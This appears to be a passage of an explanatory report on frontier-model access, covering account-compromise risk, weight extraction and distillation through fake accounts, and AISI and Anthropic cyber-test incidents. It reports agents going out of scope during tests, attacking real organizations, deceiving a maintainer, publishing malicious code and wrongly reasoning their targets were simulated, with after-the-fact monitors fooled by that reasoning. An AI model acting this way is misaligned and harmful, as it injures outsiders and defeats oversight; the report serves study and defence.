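Suppose, for illustration, that each of *n* accounts has a chance *p* of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. Each account stays safe with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table uses assumed values of *p*, not measured ones.

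| Yearly chance per account | 50 accounts | 200 accounts | 2,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

At 0.1% per account, a developer with 50 accounts would probably go years without an incident, while one with 2,000 should expect about two a year. Glasswing had about 50 organizations in April and 200 in June, but a large company may have many users. If each of the 200 organizations had ten users, the last column would apply. Making each account ten times safer offsets a tenfold increase in accounts, so 200 accounts at 0.1% and 2,000 at 0.01% give the same result.

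The same formula applies to copies of the weights, except that the risk continues for as long as the model is worth stealing. If 50 research groups each hold a copy for five years, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 22%.

#### Why the accounts are not independent

The assumption of independence is doubtful because many accounts depend on the same suppliers and software, so a weakness in one widely used tool can put accounts at many organizations at risk together. Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to many different AI models. One group of hackers compromised LiteLLM, and another used that to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. According to Tom's Hardware, the clues that led to Mythos came from this breach.

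Accounts that share a weakness can be compromised together. Suppose that 2,000 accounts belong to 40 vendors with 50 accounts each, and that a break-in at a vendor exposes all 50. If each vendor has a 0.1% yearly chance of a break-in, the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 4%, compared with 86% if each account had the same risk independently. The expected number of compromised accounts is still two a year, but they are compromised 50 at a time. So for a given *p*, the simple formula can overstate the chance of an incident and greatly understate its size.

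Accounts also differ in how well people protect them, and attackers look for the weakest. If 49 accounts each have a 0.1% chance of compromise and one careless contractor's account has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised is 9.5%, almost double the figure for 50 equally safe accounts. In April one of the attackers was an insider, so the relevant risk for that account was the employee's willingness to share access.

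#### What lowers the risk

Expiry dates shorten the time in which an account can be compromised. If the risk is steady through the year, an account that closes after one month has a twelfth of the yearly risk. For 2,000 such accounts at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one compromise falls from 86% to about 15%, provided that the developer doesn't renew them all. Expiry matters most for people who have changed jobs or finished a project but whose logins still work. IANS Research recommends short-lived credentials, regular access reviews and prompt removal of departing contractors. But the contractor's employee in the April case was still in the job, so an expiry date tied to employment would not have helped. Replacing keys frequently would not have helped either, because a current employee receives each new key.

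Hardware keys are small devices that use a stored secret to prove to a website that the user has the device. They protect against fake login pages and stolen passwords because a remote thief does not have the device. They cannot stop an employee from logging in and typing prompts for friends, so they would reduce *p* a good deal for honest users but hardly at all for an insider who wants to share access.

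Monitoring mostly reduces how long an intrusion lasts. With two compromises a year, each lasting 14 days, unauthorized users would have the model for 28 days a year. If the developer noticed each compromise within a day, that would fall to at most two days. Such monitoring would have been useful in April, when the group's prompts were innocuous but its use of Mythos was out of place from the first request.

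These figures also bear on whether Anthropic could have admitted a few safety research groups. If every account has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, adding ten accounts to 200 raises the yearly chance of at least one compromise from 18% to 19%. If the ten new accounts are less secure and have a 1% chance each, it rises to 26%. The extra risk depends much more on how well the new groups protect their accounts than on the addition of ten accounts. A developer can reduce it by lending the groups managed computers and restricting each account to the model it needs.

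## Copying a model through its answers

An approved user who never shares a login can still keep the model's answers and use them to copy it. Model extraction and distillation are two ways to do this, and both need only query access. Extraction calculates some of the model's exact weights from its outputs, though the best-known attack on commercial language models recovered only a single layer. Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first. It recovers no weights, but it can transfer skills, and companies have collected well over a hundred million answers for it.

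### Calculating weights from token scores

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole last layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20. Nobody had previously extracted precise internal numbers from a language model in commercial use.

The attack depends on how a language model finishes its computation. For each prompt, the model arrives at an internal list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The last layer turns this list into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, and a standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities. If **g** is the internal list and **W** is the last layer, a table of weights with *l* rows and *h* columns, then the scores are

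**z** = **W** · **g**

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 scores. The lists of scores therefore occupy only a small part of the space they could fill, and the dimension of that part is the model's width. Similarly, points on a flat sheet of paper have three coordinates in a room but lie on a two-dimensional surface.

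An analyst with enough lists of scores can measure this dimension by putting them side by side in a matrix **Q**. Then **Q** = **W** · **H**, where the columns of **H** are the internal lists, and the rank of **Q** (the number of columns that are not combinations of the others) can't exceed *h*. In practice the rank reaches *h* once there are enough prompts. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the rank stopped growing at almost exactly 2,048. On the small version of GPT-2, which has an official width of 768, the method gave 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

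The same data are enough to recover **W** itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix **G**, a model with last layer **W** · **G** and internal lists **G**⁻¹ · **g** produces the same scores, so it is impossible to tell from the scores alone which version the developer has.

Commercial interfaces did not show all the scores, but OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the top few tokens and make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the scores by combining these two features. They tested five models with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right but asked the researchers not to publish two.

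| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Unpublished | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Unpublished | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers did not carry out the extractions marked as estimates, to protect the weights.

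In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which has a width of 8,192, the last layer holds only about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. The earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, so the argument about dimensions does not apply to them. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further and no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. But a model's width does give a clue to its total size, which OpenAI and Google were keeping secret.

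After the researchers warned them, both companies changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper proposes is to stop users from combining the two features in one request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Users who can still shift the odds of tokens they choose can infer the scores from which token comes out, so hiding the probabilities altogether would not have been enough.

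Later that year, *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gave a theoretical result about copying whole models through queries. It covers a class of simplified models that includes hidden Markov models, one of the oldest kinds of language model. Commercial systems such as Claude and GPT are far more complex, so the result does not show how to copy them.

Carlini and colleagues left open whether extraction was a greater threat than distillation. Based on the public evidence from 2026, distillation is a much greater threat than extraction.

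### Distillation through fake accounts

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation isn't illegal, but OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a Chinese company that wants Claude's answers in bulk has to hide where its requests come from.

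Some projects need few answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

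The campaigns that American companies have complained about are mostly far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic raised its figures again in September, to almost 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, according to a Ukrainian news summary, Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026). Google's case, reported in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is much smaller.

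| Accused company | Model queried | Exchanges or queries | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Gemini | 100,000 | Google |
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic, February |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million | Anthropic, February |
| Alibaba | Claude | Nearly 29 million, April to June | Anthropic, June |
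| Alibaba | Claude | 151 million, May to July | Anthropic, September |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so they should not be added together.

Each account contributed little to these totals. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the one in the June letter about 1,160. A busy programmer could exceed either number in a few weeks, so a limit on each account would have done little to stop the copying. The companies bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

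Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing activity across accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Some requests carried metadata that pointed to particular employees. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

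On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and Federal Bureau of Investigation made the accusation official in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

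According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable had been on sale for only three months by then, and it has the same weights as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) also mentions one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The agencies' lists of models that DeepSeek and Moonshot queried include Fable 5 but no version of Mythos, so Moonshot could apparently get what it wanted through the public product.

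The advisory is less reliable on some details. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and both came out after that period. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but they cannot have contributed to the original R1, which was already available in early 2025.

### How much of the narrowing gap it explains

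Chinese officials do not accept that distillation is wrong in itself. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the AI company SenseTime, who also called distillation a standard technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

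Anthropic and the US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false identities and violations of terms of use, which the Chinese reply does not address.

Sources disagree about how much China's developers owe to distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been more cautious in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that distillation campaigns let foreign companies release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

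Both sides have an interest in whether Chinese progress is attributed to copying. Anthropic supports US export controls on chips, and if Chinese progress comes from copying, it is not evidence that those controls have failed. Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

The published volumes fit both accounts to some extent. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude look too few to be the core of a development programme, although Anthropic could count only those it detected on its own model. Alibaba's 151 million could supply a lot of training material for coding and tool use. But distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for computing power, as AsiaOne notes, and a few thousand answers can improve a company's model only if it is already good. Distillation probably explains much of the improvement in the skills the copiers asked about, but the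 public evidence that it is the main reason the overall gap has narrowed is much weaker.

### How much a vetted user could copy

An outside evaluator may send more queries than one would expect. Suppose a group tests a model on 500 tasks, ten times each, under three sets of conditions, for a total of 15,000 runs. If the model works as an agent and takes 40 steps per run, and each step counts as an exchange, the test produces 600,000 exchanges. That is four times DeepSeek's reported volume, but 0.4% of Alibaba's.

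A cap high enough to allow serious evaluation would therefore stop a campaign as large as Alibaba's, but not one the size of DeepSeek's or the university project with 5,000 answers. The price of access limits copying in a similar way. At the original price of Claude Mythos Preview, an exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens would cost about 28 cents. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have cost about $42 million, while a research grant of $10,000 in credits would pay for about 36,000 exchanges.

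The evaluator's answers are also less useful for training than their number suggests. Thirty attempts at each of 500 tasks cover only 500 problems, and a copier would prefer thousands of different ones. But an evaluator's traffic can look much like a copier's. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for many repetitive prompts focused on a few abilities, and a benchmark also produces this pattern.

Evaluators can resemble people trying to copy a model, and a developer that confuses the two could spoil the research. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to make them less useful as training data. An evaluator who received altered responses by mistake would unknowingly publish measurements of a degraded model. A developer that uses such countermeasures should exempt approved evaluators and confirm the exemption to them in writing.

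This is safe enough because the developer knows who the users are. Alibaba could replace any account it lost, but a research institute that Anthropic catches copying cannot return under another name a day later. Carlini and colleagues rejected simple rate limits partly because one attacker can pose as many users, and detecting this requires a provider to pool all users' query records, which puts their privacy at risk. The problem is much smaller in a group of 50 organizations whose identities the developer has checked. A cap on each organization's queries also limits what a thief can collect with a stolen login.

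The checks have to be thorough, though. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because people most commonly exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. An access programme that admitted researchers on the basis of a university email address alone would be an easy target.

#### Public and withheld models

The risk that a vetted group adds depends on what a copier can already get elsewhere. If ten evaluators each collected 600,000 answers from a model on public sale and leaked them all, copiers would gain 6 million answers. If copiers could already collect 151 million through fake accounts, the leak would give them 4% more. The gain in value would probably be smaller, since later answers tend to repeat information from earlier ones.

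When only approved users can query a model, the same leak would be the copiers' only source of its answers. Even a few thousand answers could matter, because they would be the first examples of skills that no public model has. Mythos Preview was in this position between April and June 2026. An approved user who passed on its answers then would have given a copier data that could not have been collected with 25,000 fake accounts.

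Two facts reduce this risk. First, the period was short, and the earlier answers would have lost most of their advantage once Fable 5 went on sale. Second, copiers could make progress without access to the withheld model. According to Chen and Zhang, Anthropic argued in its letter about Alibaba that distillation helps China reach the Preview's level sooner, and Alibaba was copying models that were on sale.

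Since June, the copying risk has come mainly from answers that Fable's classifiers withhold from the public but approved Mythos users can get. A company that trained on working exploits from Mythos could end up with a model that writes exploits and has none of Anthropic's safeguards. Letting ten alignment researchers study ordinary conversations with Mythos would give copiers almost nothing they can't already buy.

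A developer should therefore limit the types of answers it returns as well as the number. An evaluator of cyber abilities may only need to know whether an exploit worked. The developer could run the test and return the result while keeping the exploit code on its own servers. The evaluator would still have to read some full transcripts to check the scoring, but a few dozen might be enough.

### Raw reasoning and token probabilities

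Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of it. Copiers want the full text because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's real reasoning, and by September some campaigns had found ways to make Claude output it directly.

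Evaluators want the same text because it may show that a model has recognized a test or plans to hide something from the user. A summary can leave out the one sentence that shows this. Even the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose includes the raw text.

A developer that hides a model's reasoning and shows everyone only summaries hurts evaluators more than copiers. A copier can train on invented reasoning, provided that it is sensible and leads to the right answer. But an evaluator who wants to know why the model did something loses the best evidence, and learns little from an explanation the model made up afterwards.

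A developer can give evaluators the text without giving them a training set. It could let them search and read the transcripts on its servers but block bulk downloads. It could also run the evaluators' software over all 15,000 transcripts, return the counts, and release the full text of, say, 200 that the software flagged, far fewer than the 5,000 answers in the Shanghai project. The evaluators would have to trust that the developer had run the software on the complete records, which is awkward because the developer is the party under examination. The developer could let them partly check this by choosing some transcripts at random and reading them in full.

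Token probabilities are easier to share. With them, an evaluator can estimate how likely a model is to give a rare harmful reply without sampling thousands of times, or spot unusually high probabilities on a test's text, which suggest that the test was in the training data. They also help copiers, because a list of likely next tokens carries more information than the single token the model outputs. But the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated poses a modest danger that is fairly easy to control. It recovered one layer, and the copy has no known use. Even finding the width of the larger GPT-3.5 models could take tens of millions of queries. A developer can show approved evaluators the top few probabilities, deny them the setting that lets users shift the odds of particular tokens, and investigate any account that sends millions of tiny requests.

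## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization within the British government's science department, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. Developers give it access to some models before release and without the usual filters. In spring 2026, AISI used this access to test how well Claude Mythos Preview could carry out cyberattacks. In July, during a similar test of Claude Mythos 5 and other models, AI agents went onto the live internet and tried to attack people and organizations unconnected to the test.

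### What a trusted tester receives

AISI tested Mythos Preview before deployment and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development. As a trusted tester, AISI can also switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, according to its *Incident Report*.

A low score on a filtered model may mean only that the filter blocked the request. Clever users or people who steal the model might get past the filter, so a government needs to know what the model can do without it. Early results also give the developer time to strengthen its filters before release. AISI argued in 2024 that a government tester can add national security expertise.

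Testers did not need to see the model's weights or activations for these cyber tests. A language model only produces text, so testers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs the commands it writes and sends back the results. The model normally stays on the developer's servers, but the commands run on the tester's machines, so the tester decides what the agent can reach.

### The results from April and May 2026

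AISI gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. One was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged five runs per model at this level and allowed up to 50 million tokens in each.

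Such challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack may need dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent must work through. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

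The second range, "Cooling Tower", focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not finish the range in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the test provided little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial controls.

The newer checkpoint did better, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May.

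| Range | Mythos Preview, April results | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of at least three successes would occur by chance about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, given nine successes in twenty attempts). Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence of an improvement, because no model had finished it before.

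Anthropic's partners may already have had the newer checkpoint. Logan Graham, who heads Glasswing at Anthropic, wrote that the May results were for the model Anthropic shipped when the project launched. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by thezvi, quotes his post. His account fits Epoch AI's distinction between a weaker early version and the one partners received. If Graham is right, AISI's first results understated what about 50 organizations could already do with the model. An evaluator that tests an early version has to test the final one too, because its published scores will otherwise be for a model that nobody else uses.

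AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which would take a 16-minute horizon to about 45 minutes in a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would take the same horizon to about 94 minutes.

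Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends, but AISI could not tell how far above. Its suite had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. The expert times are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. An access programme that gives researchers too few tokens can therefore make a dangerous model look safer than it is. At Glasswing's list price, 100 million tokens would cost at least $2,500, so a researcher with $10,000 in credits could pay for at most four full attempts.

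### What Anthropic's own report could not establish

Anthropic had a commercial interest in claiming that its model was exceptional. The sceptic whom Marcus quoted in April wanted to know how much humans had contributed to the model's discoveries. On AISI's ranges, the model worked by itself once AISI had given it a goal and network access. AISI, which does not sell AI, reported the result.

AISI could also put rival companies' models through the same tests. Anthropic cannot switch off OpenAI's classifiers, so it could not have compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 on equal terms. Mythos Preview's April results on The Last Ones were no better than those GPT-5.5 later got, which made it look less exceptional, but the comparison made it look more exceptional in May.

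Comparisons across developers also help show how much time defenders gain when a developer withholds a model. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3, which US agencies say Moonshot trained partly on Claude's answers. It still trailed the leading closed American models, so copying had apparently not closed the gap in hacking ability, perhaps because Claude Fable 5's classifiers divert questions about cybersecurity.

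AISI said that its ranges had no active defenders and few of the security tools that a real company would use, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The law firm Stephenson Harwood concluded that AISI had confirmed part of Anthropic's claims and debunked extreme fears about the model. The claim about debunking fears goes too far, because a range without defenders cannot show whether the model would beat them. AISI wrote only that it could not say for sure whether the model would do so.

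### The incident of 25 to 28 July

In late July, AISI compared an existing range with a new one by running seven models on them, 122 times in all. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, directed at real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
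| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

Mythos 5 went out of scope in about 21% of its runs. This figure is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and used. The five other models stayed in scope, but this is weak evidence that any one of them is safe. If their runs were divided evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would have about a 12% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

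AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

The response to the alert was quick, but the alert came three days after the first out-of-scope actions. The most serious sequence alone lasted more than a day, judging by a 34.5-hour timeline from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduced. Detection also took some luck, since AISI's general monitoring reacted to Tor. An agent using only ordinary connections might have continued until its run ended.

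### How much was the test's fault

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. They therefore did not have to escape containment. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the test's scope. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no system for monitoring the runs in real time.

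AISI had some warning that this was risky. In April, it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the organization running it and one of the human operators. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

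Willison was surprised that AISI had put no limits on the network, but given that, the attacks did not surprise him. Outside experts disagreed about what to blame. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind such incidents, because people had asked these systems to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. Agents from several developers had taken actions that nobody had authorized, even though the companies have strong financial reasons to prevent this. He thought AISI's experiment was reasonable but agreed that it should have had purpose-built monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," said Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

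The flawed prompts cannot fully explain why agents went out of scope, because some did so even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for AISI to examine the model's role further. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less pronounced results.

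Mitchell is right that AISI created the opportunity, but a human tester who knew an attack would hurt real people would be expected to stop and ask. Anthropic's study of the incident came out on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that both studies found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. The studies differed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized they were in a test. If recognition is the reason, good behaviour in a simulation is poor evidence of how a model will act outside one.

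### Anthropic's incidents at an outside partner

Agents in OpenAI's tests, like those in AISI's, reached real targets. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

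Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into the systems of real organizations, three in all. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run such tests. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

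The search missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic came across it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. On 9 September it disclosed the incident and the scan's result in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

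These incidents did more damage than AISI's. In one, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organization's live data. In another, malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed anything. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, compared with three days at AISI, though testers who know that the internet connection is open at least have a reason to check for such incidents.

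OpenAI had a similar failure at the same supplier, Irregular, where its models broke into a real website that shared a name with a fictional target. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a source familiar with the matter attributed this to the companies not having fully agreed on how to run tests with internet access.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment. It changed its mind in September, after restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the record with edited evidence about where the model was. Clearer evidence that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the model had been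 reckless. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic then built a simulated challenge that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### What the incidents taught, and at what price

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed that the model could misbehave this seriously. Tests with the safeguards off did, so the access that put outsiders at risk also produced some of the year's more important safety findings. Anthropic calculated that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents. A tester limited to the public version would probably have caused none of that damage, but would also have learned much less about how the model behaves without safeguards.

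But most of this could have been learned without real victims. AISI and Anthropic both later reproduced the behaviour in simulations. In September, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also attempted unsanctioned attacks of the same general kind, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Results from simulations are harder to interpret, because a model that reasons "this is only a test" is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 has used the same justification when it was false.

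The incidents also delayed other research. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, about two months later. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and had resumed them by the end of August. Evaluators may get only a few weeks with a model before its release, so a pause this long can leave them no time to test it.

### New rules for testers

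AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made with support from the NCSC: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs its tests and their environments. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing before the incident, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also notes, but AISI now has to justify it for each test.

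Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- **Isolation.** The agent works in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the tester checks this before every evaluation. Tests that need the internet require a separate discussion with Anthropic.
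- **A trial escape.** Under close supervision, the tester first asks the model to find a way out of the sandbox and report it.
- **Solvable tasks.** The tester confirms that each challenge has a solution, because agents often look for other routes when it has none.
- **Stated limits.** The prompt lists which targets and actions the tester allows.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

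Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction applies whether or not a connection exists, but if a description is false, a model that finds a working connection may treat it as part of the simulation.

The monitor has to do more than read the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incident records, those that reviewed reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because, like the model, they accepted the argument that everything was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught such behaviour.

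Isolation makes a test less realistic, since human attackers can look things up and download tools. A range can restore some of that realism by including copies of the tools an agent is likely to need. It would still be a poor test of attacks that depend on searching the wider internet, and AISI will have to decide case by case whether testing those attacks is worth the risk.

### Exposure on the tester's side

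A simple formula separates the things that determine how often a test affects outsiders. Suppose that a tester makes *n* runs, that the model tries to act outside the permitted scope in a fraction *r* of them, and that the environment lets such an attempt through with probability *q*. The expected number of runs that reach real targets is

*n* × *r* × *q*

In AISI's test of Mythos 5, *n* was 43, *r* was about 0.21, and *q* was effectively 1 because the internet was open, which gives nine runs that reached real targets. If AISI had isolated its range, with a 1% chance that the isolation failed, the expected number would have been 0.09. But large developers run far more tests. With the same *r* and a 1% chance of failed isolation, 10,000 runs would produce about 21 that reached real targets. These would probably come in clusters, since one wrong network setting exposes every run in that environment,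 as happened with the four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company.

Switching off the classifiers raises *r*, or at least removes a barrier that would have stopped some of the attempts. Better-aligned models lower *r*, but the newer models, at 30% in Anthropic's simulation, still need containment. As AISI (2026) wrote in October, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

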